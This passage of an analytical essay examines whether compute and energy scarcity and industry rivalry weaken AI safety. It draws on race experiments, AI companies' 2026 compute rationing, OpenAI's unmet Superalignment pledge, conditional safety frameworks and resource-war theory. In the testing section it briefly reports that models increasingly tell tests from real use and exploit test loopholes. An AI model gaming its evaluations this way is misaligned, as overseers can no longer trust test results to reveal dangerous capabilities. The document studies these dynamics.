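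Scarcity makes deliberate restraint more effective. Halving the research share delays the lab's finish by only 4.1 months when compute doubles every six months, but if compute did not grow, the same cut would make the lab finish more than 40% later.

### Who goes without

The calculation assumes that a shortage falls evenly on everything a lab does, which is the least likely outcome. A company can protect its training runs by rationing the compute it sells to customers. For example, a lab that sells 45 of its 100 units of compute could absorb the loss of a fifth of its chips by cutting sales to 25 units, without taking any compute from training.

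Customers appear to have been the first to lose out. Anthropic says in a filing that its compute is "a single, fungible pool" and that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. At least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan infers that the company sells less service than it could to keep chips for research. These shares include free users and some safety work, so they do not show that capability research alone has grown.

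Leading companies can also outbid everyone else. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion, four times as much, in the same quarter of 2026, while the computing power of the chips sold worldwide grew about 2.5 times a year. This suggests that Anthropic's share of the world's compute was growing, although spending is an imperfect measure of chips because prices change. Anthropic was also among the fastest-growing companies. For such a company, a worldwide shortage might raise bills and annoy customers without much delaying its next model.

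Universities, small companies and independent safety researchers could then go without, since they have no customers whose use they could limit to free up compute. This shortage would hardly lower B, because the leading developers would keep their pace. It could raise M and U by leaving fewer outsiders able to study advanced systems or check developers' claims about them. A global limit is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown at the frontier until it becomes tight enough that the richest buyers can't get around it.

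### Energy bills and thin margins

Competition may also make a shortage more effective. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a government that decides how much renewable power to provide and an AI developer that decides how capable a system to build. In the model, energy use rises faster than capability, and whether the developer stops short of the most capable system depends on whether the system's market value rises even faster than its energy use.

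Suppose capability x runs from 0 to 1, and energy costs 8x<sup>1.5</sup>. If customers will pay 10x, profit is highest at x = 0.69, so the developer stops there. If they will pay 10x<sup>2</sup>, each improvement adds more revenue than the last, and the developer goes to 1.

If a competitor arrives and reduces what each developer can charge by a tenth, to 9x or 9x<sup>2</sup>, the best choice falls from 0.69 to 0.56 in the first market. In the second, the developer still chooses 1 but earns less.

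Gui and Dai find something similar when they add a second developer to their own model. Competition reduces profit margins and makes developers more sensitive to energy costs, which encourages them to use renewable power. If the market is lucrative enough, however, margins stay large enough for both to pursue the most capable systems, even on fossil fuels. Gui and Dai study emissions rather than misalignment, but their result matters here because competition for customers could slow capability growth when energy is expensive, whereas competition to be first speeds it up. They think market value may be rising at least as fast as energy needs near today's frontier, in which case expensive power would do little to hold developers back.

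In their model, more renewable power can therefore enable more AI development, and in the less lucrative kind of market it does so by making further capability cheaper. A government that ended a dispute over scarce electricity by building more power stations might loosen one of the few constraints on AI developers in its territory.

### What happens when a shortage ends

A slowdown may create what researchers call a compute overhang, a stock of unused chips that makes later progress faster. Suppose the lab in Gan's scenario stops capability research for its first 12 months but keeps acquiring chips at the usual rate. At the end of the pause it has four times as much compute, and since the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, its research moves twice as fast. It then needs about 11 months to finish instead of 18, so the year's pause delays the end point by about five months.

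People usually cite a compute overhang as a reason against pausing, but Gan points out that it can also reduce the danger. A lab with more chips spends fewer months at each dangerous level of capability, so an early pause can help even if safety researchers learn nothing from it. But moving faster doesn't change the danger of training each stronger system.

That argument is about a lab without rivals. When there is a rival, it matters who controls the chips. If one company stops training and its cloud supplier rents the same chips to a competitor, the pause speeds up the competitor. Gan's allocation model includes rivals only as a deadline that the lab must meet, so it can't show how often this would happen. It also takes the growth of the lab's compute as given, because companies order most of it years ahead. A company with idle chips would eventually order fewer, but chips already ordered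 would keep arriving for some time.

Shortages differ in how much unused hardware they leave behind. When factories cannot make enough chips, developers have no stockpile to switch on when the shortage ends. A rule against large training runs leaves working data centres that could return to training quickly, which is a difficulty for proposals to cap research compute. A shortage of electricity may be worse for safety than either, because a developer can keep buying chips while it waits for a grid connection. When the connection comes, the developer switches them all on at once, possibly well before rivals further back in the queue have any power.

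## Evidence from experiments and from AI companies

Race models show what developers would do if they weighed the danger and the prize exactly as the equations assume. Researchers have studied how people actually respond by running simplified AI races as experiments, and AI companies have left a record of promises, budgets and revised policies. Experimenters can vary one factor at a time, but only with small stakes. The stakes for companies are enormous, but the effects of rivalry, scarce chips and the need for money are hard to separate because companies face all three at once.

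### A race for 100 points

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to act as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, two players simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Unsafe also earns more points immediately. Two Safe players get 1 point each and two Unsafe players get 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one gets 2.4 and leaves the other with 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each one that follows. When it ends, the player in front wins 100 points, or both get 50 if they are tied.

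Only the winner risks a setback that wipes out all its points. The chance of this is a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe. At a maximum of 60%, a winner who played Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of losing everything. A loser keeps its small payments however often it played Unsafe.

From these rules one can work out what a player should expect from a race of nine rounds, the average length:

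| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Unsafe once against a Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

Players are tempted to edge ahead at every level of risk. At 10% risk, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so neither has much reason to hold back. At 90% risk, constantly playing Unsafe is ruinous, but a single Unsafe round against a careful rival turns a tie into a win and adds only a 10% chance of a setback.

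Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected a person's taste for gambling, measured before the race, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

After seeing those results, they added the group with a 10% maximum. Its members played Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, so people did respond to a big enough difference in risk. (A caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the effect sizes and the discussion agree with the one given here.)

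The more interesting results come from analyses that the researchers chose after their predictions failed, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. For a player with an otherwise 50% chance of switching, that means a chance of about 65%. The effect is borderline in the kind of analysis that Domingos and Han had registered beforehand. If rivals' choices made no difference, chance alone would produce an association this strong about 6% of the time.

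The finding in the paper's title is less certain. Each step a player was behind raised the odds of Unsafe play by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had been Safe. This effect is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Players who had just been Unsafe against a Safe rival were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe again when they were ahead. Domingos and Han review other research on contests, which finds that people often gamble more when they are unlikely to win. That makes the idea plausible, but this experiment adds only a little support for it.

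The evidence better supports the claim that people copy each other. This matters because the optimistic race models depend on developers responding to a rival's restraint with their own. A player who copies a rival will stay careful as long as the rival does, but will also copy a single lapse and so spread it.

The experiment can't show that competition makes people careless, because nobody played without a rival for comparison. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the race models one company's disaster ruins the others too. Nothing was scarce, so players never had to split limited resources between speed and safety.

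### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, had seven AI models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the rate of playing Unsafe was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. People had played Unsafe 56% of the time.

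Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did. It played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This resembles the prediction of Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which profitable strategies spread through a population. At the model's main setting, Unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, whereas people's play barely changed between those two levels.

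Changing a model's instructions could matter more than any feature of the game. When the researchers told a model that its company's executive liked risk rather than avoided it, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this isn't a clean test of the theory that more racers mean more danger.

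Pham and colleagues warn that a model can return a valid move without understanding the game. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the standings only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models may well do better, since several are much stronger, but the researchers did not give them the same test. The results are therefore poor evidence about human executives. They might become more relevant if companies let AI agents decide how fast to develop and how long to test. The wording of the agents' instructions could then matter as much as what rivals do.

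### Who lost chips in 2026

In late March 2026, as compute ran short, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude began using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video service, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million. In June, Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it lacked capacity, and Meta told its staff to economise, as Constantin reported in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026).

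AI companies' own researchers also lost out in the competition for compute. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher who had left to start a company. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He soon left for OpenAI, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026).

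Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, also clashed with the company's cloud business, which rents computing to outside customers, over the limited supply of Google's own AI chips. 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, adds that cloud executives hoped a change of leadership at DeepMind would ease the dispute. 量子位's *硅谷AI现状* reports that Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as head of the laboratory in August, had long complained that his projects lacked compute.

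Scarcity meant that somebody at Google had to go without, but competition with rivals had more to do with who it was. In April, after Anthropic previewed a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of DeepMind employees to work faster, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒曝谷歌AI重组内幕* (2026), which draws on the same investigation. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), the original Reuters report, describes Brin urging key staff to commit fully to Gemini to close the gap with competitors. 量子位 reports that Brin sometimes stepped in to move compute to projects he thought important and pressed for more resources for AI that improves itself. Google would have had fewer disputes with twice as many chips, but Brin would still have had the same reason to hurry.

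Scarcity had a different effect on SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models. It now earns more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026). Elon Musk has sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects, such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine, and has warned that renting out chips might pay better than developing new AI. High rents give a weaker competitor a reason to leave the race, which is an improvement in most race models. But the chips go to the leaders, so the race among them may speed up.

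The shortage has hit small companies harder than large ones. According to 量子位, the hourly price of an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and some cloud suppliers began demanding multi-year contracts with up to 30% paid in advance. A small safety organisation that rents chips for its experiments would face the same terms.

By late November the shortage showed signs of easing. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, and Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on some 50,000 older chips. This may provide a test that has been missing. If scarcity has been limiting safety work, companies should give safety researchers a larger share of compute as chips become cheaper, whereas if rivalry has been limiting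 it, they will use the additional chips for the next model.

### The 20% pledge

The customers, product teams and capability researchers who lost compute in 2026 were not working on safety. The best-documented case of a safety team running short of compute is OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team's work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded the team less than a year later.

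Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the OpenAI safety team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. All of them said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but managers routinely turned the team down. The team published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a lack of compute delayed its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Tech Brew reports that a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

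The size of the shortfall depends on what the promise meant, which nobody had told the team, according to one of Kahn's sources. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, the pledge was worth 20 units over four years. Spread evenly, that would be 5 units a year, or 5% of the company's compute at the start and only 2% once the total had grown to 250. A team that got 1% to 2% would still have fallen short for most of the first year, but by much less than a comparison with 20% suggests. OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, but the team was disbanded before then.

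OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, publicly thanked Leike and said that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI said it was still keeping its commitment, which it now said covered safety work across the whole company. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which tied the compute to the new team. A company-wide definition could also include a lot of ordinary product testing.

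Scarce compute made the conflict possible, since a company with chips to spare would have had no reason to refuse the safety team's requests. But scarcity doesn't explain why the safety team was the one that didn't get enough. Leike blamed the emphasis on products, which bring in both money and market position. Office politics also mattered. In November 2023 Sutskever, the only team member with enough influence to argue for its share, voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after that, while a sixth said the problems had existed from the beginning. Chips were scarce both before and after the vote, so if the five are right, scarcity doesn't explain why the problems got worse.

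### Less time for testing

Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 2025) that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, when they had once had months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly and keep ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

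Both accounts could be right. Software can now run in an hour tests that once took a team a week, so a shorter testing period may be just as thorough. But one tester of GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months in, and faster software does not help testers who have not yet thought of the right question to ask. Bengio and colleagues also find that testing has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Companies therefore needed more from their tests at about the time OpenAI was shortening its testing period. In the product B × M × U, testing mainly affects U, the chance that a failure goes uncorrected, because developers can try to fix the faults it finds.

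Rivalry is the most likely cause here, though the testimony comes from people who disliked the change. A shortage of chips would explain a delay in testing more easily than a deadline.

Companies that are racing each other also sometimes accept delays or extra work for the sake of safety. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying it needed to run more safety tests. Anyone can keep and modify a published model, so the company could not have withdrawn it later. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

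Competition can also delay a release, so a delay isn't always evidence of caution. By August 2026 Google had put off its next flagship Gemini model by about two months because it still trailed competitors at programming and other tasks, according to 凤凰网科技. Releasing a second-best model can be worse for a company than releasing late. The extra weeks give safety testers more time only if the developers stop changing the model long enough for it to be tested.

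### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, judge that this will not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

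In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. By late 2024 the policy stated that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had already created the same danger. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not, as Perrigo reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Perrigo that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors went ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publish regular risk reports.

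Of all the cases, these most clearly show rivalry weakening a safety commitment, because the companies give it as their reason. They don't involve competition for chips or electricity. Rivalry also doesn't fully explain them. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which makes any promise that depends on the threshold difficult to keep. And a company that simply wanted to sell more could use a rival's conduct as an excuse.

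The argument for such clauses is the same as in Tan's model, where a player who holds back gains nothing because the other deploys anyway. If a dangerous system is already in use, one more careful company may reduce the total danger very little. A conditional promise might also restrain a rival who knows that breaking its own promise would free the others from theirs. This only works if each company can see accurately what the others are doing. Players in Domingos and Han's experiment could look up their rival's last move, but a company judging a competitor's safeguards has to rely on what the competitor publishes. The company also has a commercial interest in finding those safeguards inadequate.

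A company may not have used the permission a clause gives it, and not all the revisions have loosened commitments. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a few governments have begun to turn some of the practices into law. Many of these companies had no written policy a few years earlier. More companies have now made commitments, but two of the leaders have made theirs depend more on what others do.

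### Spending more and falling behind

A company can give safety a smaller share of its budget and still spend more on it, which critics overlook if they mention only the share. When Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled, a safety team whose share of it halved would still have had twice as much to spend as before.

Whether the amount spent on safety matters more than its size relative to capability spending depends on the kind of safety work. Some problems only have to be solved once, such as finding a method for reading a model's internal workings. More money brings the solution sooner, whatever the rest of the company spends. Other work has to keep pace with capability, because each new model needs its own tests and may fail in new ways. In that work, a safety team whose budget doubles could still fall behind if the capability budget grows eightfold. Companies seldom publish a breakdown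 of spending that would show which case applies.

Customers are another source of safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models firms that build products on a single supplier's language model. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, raise a firm's costs, and the firm can reduce them by paying for additional safety training. In equilibrium, each firm sells a quantity that falls with its own costs and rises with its rivals'. With two firms this quantity is

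q<sub>1</sub> = [2 − γ − 2c<sub>1</sub> + γc<sub>2</sub>] / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ)]

where c is a firm's cost per unit and γ measures how easily customers switch between the two. Profit is proportional to q<sup>2</sup>.

Suppose γ is 0.8 and both firms start with costs of 0.5. If one firm cuts its costs to 0.4 by making its chatbot safer, its profit before paying for the training rises by 78%, and its rival's falls by 25%, because customers switch to the safer chatbot. If both firms do the same, each firm's profit rises by only 44%. A firm that considers only its own profit therefore has a stronger reason to invest than the two firms would have if they decided together. In this example, competition increases safety, which is the opposite of its effect in the race models.

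The supplier of the language model is less reliable. Its safety work helps every firm that uses the model, but its fees recover only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's analysis also covers only minor, frequent errors and leaves out catastrophes. This restriction is crucial because customers can punish a chatbot that gives bad advice every week, but they have no experience to help them judge which developer is more likely to lose control of a system in five years. Preventing frequent errors and preventing catastrophes do overlap somewhat. A company that trains its agents to follow instructions reliably, because businesses will pay for that, may also learn something about alignment.

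### Reactors and airlines

Similar fears arose earlier in other industries, and researchers have had decades of data to test them. When US states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that made their money by selling power at market prices. The utilities could recover their costs through prices that regulators approved. Critics expected the new owners to cut spending on safety.

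Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold, before and after the sale, with reactors that kept their owners. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved. A likely reason is that an unplanned shutdown, which is a warning about safety, also loses the owner a lot of revenue. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Davis and Wolfram found that the reactors exposed to competition produced about 10% more, mainly because they were out of action less often and for shorter periods, and the maintenance that kept them running also made them safer.

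Tight budgets seem to harm safety more than competition does. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other incidents, especially the smaller ones in the group. Yet the industry's accident rate kept falling after 1978, when Congress let airlines compete on fares. Poor management may also have caused both the low profits and the accidents.

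These results are evidence against the idea that competition always erodes safety, but two features of nuclear power make competition less of a threat to safety there than in AI. First, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown, whereas AI companies' safety measures remain mostly voluntary. Second, power companies compete to run a technology they already understand, and being the first to restart a reactor brings no lasting advantage, so owners have little reason to skip an inspection. Hausman also measured mostly small events, because meltdowns are too rare to use as a measure. A company, including an AI company, could improve its everyday safety record while its risk of a disaster grows.

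The airline result suggests that a developer short of money may be more dangerous than a prosperous one with the same rivals, a possibility the race models mostly leave out. An AI company that has borrowed heavily to buy chips could run short of money if its revenue fell below expectations.

### What 272 experts think

Expert opinion shows how people who study these risks weigh the available evidence, though it can't replace evidence that is missing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey conducted in three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants rated risks in their own areas of expertise, exchanged reasons anonymously and could then change their answers.

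The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, and higher than the other 21 risks. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. With practical and affordable measures, their average estimate fell to 7%. Their estimate for misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%. The large drop for competitive dynamics may mean that the experts consider races fairly easy to restrain, or only that high estimates can drop by more.

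Neither comparison is much evidence about existential catastrophe. A catastrophe in the survey could be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cause a loss that large. The two risks also overlap, because a hurried company might release a misaligned system. An expert could count a disaster caused by such a system under both headings, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice.

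The survey did not ask about shortages of chips or power. The nearest item is environmental harm from AI, including its demand for energy. Even with affordable measures in place, the experts gave this a 12% chance of reaching the catastrophic threshold by 2030, higher than their figures for competitive dynamics and misalignment. Environmental damage can reach $100 billion through many small losses, without anyone losing control of an AI system.

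## Whether scarcity leads states into conflict, and what that does to AI safety

A company short of chips can ration its customers or pay more for supplies, but a government can also send soldiers. If scarcity drives states to fight, it threatens people whether or not anyone builds advanced AI, and the hostility might also make AI developers hastier and more secretive. Both dangers depend on shortages causing conflict, and researchers have disagreed about whether they do since the 1990s.

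### Scarcity, abundance and civil war

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon made the best-known case that scarcity leads to conflict. He wrote mainly about farmland, forests and fresh water in poor countries. In his account, when soil wears out and the population grows, each family has less to live on. Powerful groups take control of what is left, and poorer people sink further into poverty or move to places where they are unwelcome. The government collects less tax just as more people need its help, and rival leaders exploit its weakness. Homer-Dixon expected this to cause unrest and civil war more than war between states.

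Other researchers blame conflict on abundance. Rebels can sell diamonds or drugs to pay their fighters, and a government that depends on oil revenue tends to become corrupt. People with nothing rarely have the means to fight. Cattle raids are also more common when pasture is plentiful and the animals are healthy enough to be worth stealing.

*Do natural resources matter for interstate and intrastate armed conflict?* (Koubi, Spilker and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the research on both theories, for wars between and within states. It found rather weak support for the scarcity thesis and some evidence that abundance is associated with conflict. *Natural Resources and Conflict* (Vesco and colleagues) later pooled 922 estimates from 41 studies and reported a robust link between resources and conflict, whether the resources were scarce or abundant.

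These findings can be reconciled. Only 84 of the 922 estimates are about scarcity. For each estimate, Vesco and colleagues recorded the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they believe that an effect is real. The median was 1.1 for abundance and only 0.2 for scarcity. When the resources are separated, scarce land goes with more conflict and scarce water with less, so the overall result for scarcity combines opposite effects.

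The results also depend on how researchers measure abundance. Many studies use the share of raw materials in a country's economy. A war that closes factories raises that share even if miners dig up no more ore, so abundance can look like the cause of a conflict when it is partly the result. Studies that measure the stock of a resource tend to find weaker effects. Vesco and colleagues also found signs that journals favour positive results, which would inflate the averages. Mildner, Lauster and Wodni add in *Scarcity and Abundance Revisited* that researchers define scarcity, abundance and conflict so differently that their findings are hard to compare.

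For AI, the type of conflict matters more than any of this. The meta-analysis covers violence within countries, and some of its studies include conflicts with as few as one death a year. Of the studies limited to a region or country, 85% are about Africa. A failed harvest might well start a civil war there without giving an AI company in California any reason to develop AI faster.

### Why states seldom fight for oil

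Oil is a better comparison with chips, because armies and economies depend on it and powerful states compete for it. But in *The Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding examined a century of international violence and found no "classic oil war", meaning a major conflict that a state started to seize oil.

In the book's concluding chapter, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, Meierding counts one "oil gambit", Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Iraq's leaders believed that their survival was at stake and had tried every other way of raising money. Germany and Japan sent armies to capture oilfields in the Second World War, but they had started the war for other reasons. There were also fewer than twenty small "oil spats", none of which escalated. States avoided oil wars whether a barrel cost less than $10 or more than $145.

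Meierding gives four reasons not to invade for oil: an invasion damages wells and pipelines, the local population resists the occupiers, other states retaliate, and oil companies refuse to invest in conquered territory. Buying oil is nearly always cheaper than seizing it. The record for water is similar. Meierding cites research by Aaron Wolf, who found seven skirmishes but no wars over water between 1918 and 1994.

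The hardest case for this argument came in January 2026, when US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump then announced that American companies would invest in the country's oil, and officials said they wanted control of its production. Meierding (2026) answers in *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab* that the administration miscalculated the costs. By September, however, the US government had acquired a majority stake in a Venezuelan oil company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond 'Drill, Baby, Drill'*. Ziemer and Johnston (2026) report in *A New U.S.-Venezuelan Oil Partnership* that the two governments had also completed what Trump called the biggest oil deal in history.

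Venezuela is good evidence that a powerful state will use force partly for oil, but poor evidence that scarcity was the reason. The United States already produced more oil than any other country, and Klare (2026), in *Take the Oil*, traces Trump's talk of seizing foreign oilfields to 2011. The venture may not be profitable either. According to Chatham House's *US control of Venezuela’s oil may not be the bonanza* (2026), companies need many years of strong demand to justify the investment, and the spread of electric vehicles makes that doubtful.

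### How a shrinking resource can become worth seizing

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) presents an economic model of when scarcity should lead to war. One country owns a resource that will eventually run out, and another country buys it but can also arm itself and invade.

The result depends on the elasticity of demand, σ, which is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant and buyers purchase a quantity x, the price and their total spending are

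price = x<sup>−1/σ</sup>

spending = price × x = x<sup>1 − 1/σ</sup>

Suppose the quantity halves. If σ is 2, the price rises by 41% and spending falls by 29%. If σ is 0.5, the price quadruples and spending doubles. Economists call demand inelastic when σ is below 1. Demand for oil is inelastic because drivers and airlines cannot easily do without fuel. A country with inelastic demand pays more in total as the resource runs down, so it has more to gain by taking what is left.

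Here is an example with invented numbers. Let σ be 0.5, let the stock be 10 units, and let the buyer count a payment one period from now at 81% of its value today. In the model, the market then uses up a tenth of the remaining stock in each period. The buyer purchases 1 unit for 1 in the first period, and 0.9 units for 1.11 in the next. Added up and discounted, all its future payments are worth 100 divided by the stock. If it can seize the whole stock for a military cost of 15, its gain from war changes as follows:

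| Period | Stock left | Value of all future payments | Gain from invading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 12.3 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 20.9 | 5.9 |

The buyer invades at the start rather than waiting until period 4, because the companies that own the resource can see an invasion coming. If they expected one in period 4, they would sell everything beforehand to avoid losing what they had left. The buyer would then find nothing to seize in period 4 and would do better to attack in period 3, which would give the companies a reason to sell even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the unravelling of peace.

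Permanent peace would have left both the buyer and the seller better off than an immediate war, the buyer by 5. They fight because the buyer can't make a binding promise not to invade later. A limit on how much companies can extract in each period delays the war but doesn't prevent it.

The selling country's government might prevent the war by taking over sales, selling more slowly and offering terms just good enough to make an invasion unattractive. But it can't guarantee good terms in the future, so the buyer keeps arming to get them, and the seller in effect pays for the weapons. That can become so expensive that the seller prefers war, even where an open market would have kept the peace. Rival buyers make the problem worse. In one version of the model with the same numbers and 5 units of the resource per buyer, each buyer spends 10 on arms when there are two buyers and 15 when there are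 four.

War also destroys things. If the invader captures only a fraction w of the stock, its gain in the example becomes

gain = (100 / stock) × (2 − 1/w) − 15

When w is 1, this gives the figures in the table. When w is one half or less, the first term is zero or negative, and invading never brings a net gain, however scarce the resource becomes. The theory can therefore agree with Meierding's findings, because damaged wells and absent investors make w low, while local resistance and foreign retaliation raise the cost.

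Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the War of the Pacific, in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884. The countries had disagreed about a desert border for years without fighting, until the desert's guano and nitrates became valuable for fertiliser and explosives. Demand was inelastic because British farmers wouldn't switch to other fertilisers. After Chile won, nitrates brought in almost half of its government's revenue. Acemoglu and colleagues chose this case because it fits the theory well. They also list the Chaco War of the 1930s, between Paraguay and Bolivia, as a war over land wrongly believed to contain oil. Meierding argues that the oil story was false and that politicians on both sides spread it because it was useful to them.

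### Chips are easier to destroy than to steal

Chips fit the theory badly because it requires a stock that runs down, whereas factories sell more AI computing power every quarter. Chips stay scarce because demand has grown even faster. A captured stock would also lose its value quickly. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an army that seized a whole year's output would have the equivalent of only about 6% of annual sales three years later.

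A captured factory might produce nothing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. An occupier would need TSMC's engineers to keep working and suppliers in several countries to keep sending parts, chemicals and software. In the example's terms, w would be far below one half, so it would not be worth invading Taiwan for its chips. Electricity is also hard to take home, so an occupier would have to use most of it near the power stations and defend the data centres there.

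China might still invade Taiwan for other reasons. It has claimed the island since 1949, decades before anyone made advanced chips there. Meierding calls such conflicts red herrings, because they happen near a valuable resource but are about something else. Chips could still affect the decision. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would hurt China too, as long as China depends on those chips, but US export controls reduce that loss by limiting what China can buy. A war that closed TSMC's plants would be a disaster in its own right. It would also slow AI development everywhere, which would lower B, the chance that anyone builds a dangerous system within a given period.

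Destroying a rival's compute is much easier than seizing it, and can benefit the attacker even when seizing it would not. In the earlier formula, a state's security is its own capability minus its rival's. A state with 8 units that faces a rival with 10 has a security of −2. If it destroys 4 of the rival's units, its security rises to 2, although it has captured nothing. Destruction can therefore be the purpose of an attack in a contest for position, whereas in the resource model the invader loses whatever the war destroys.

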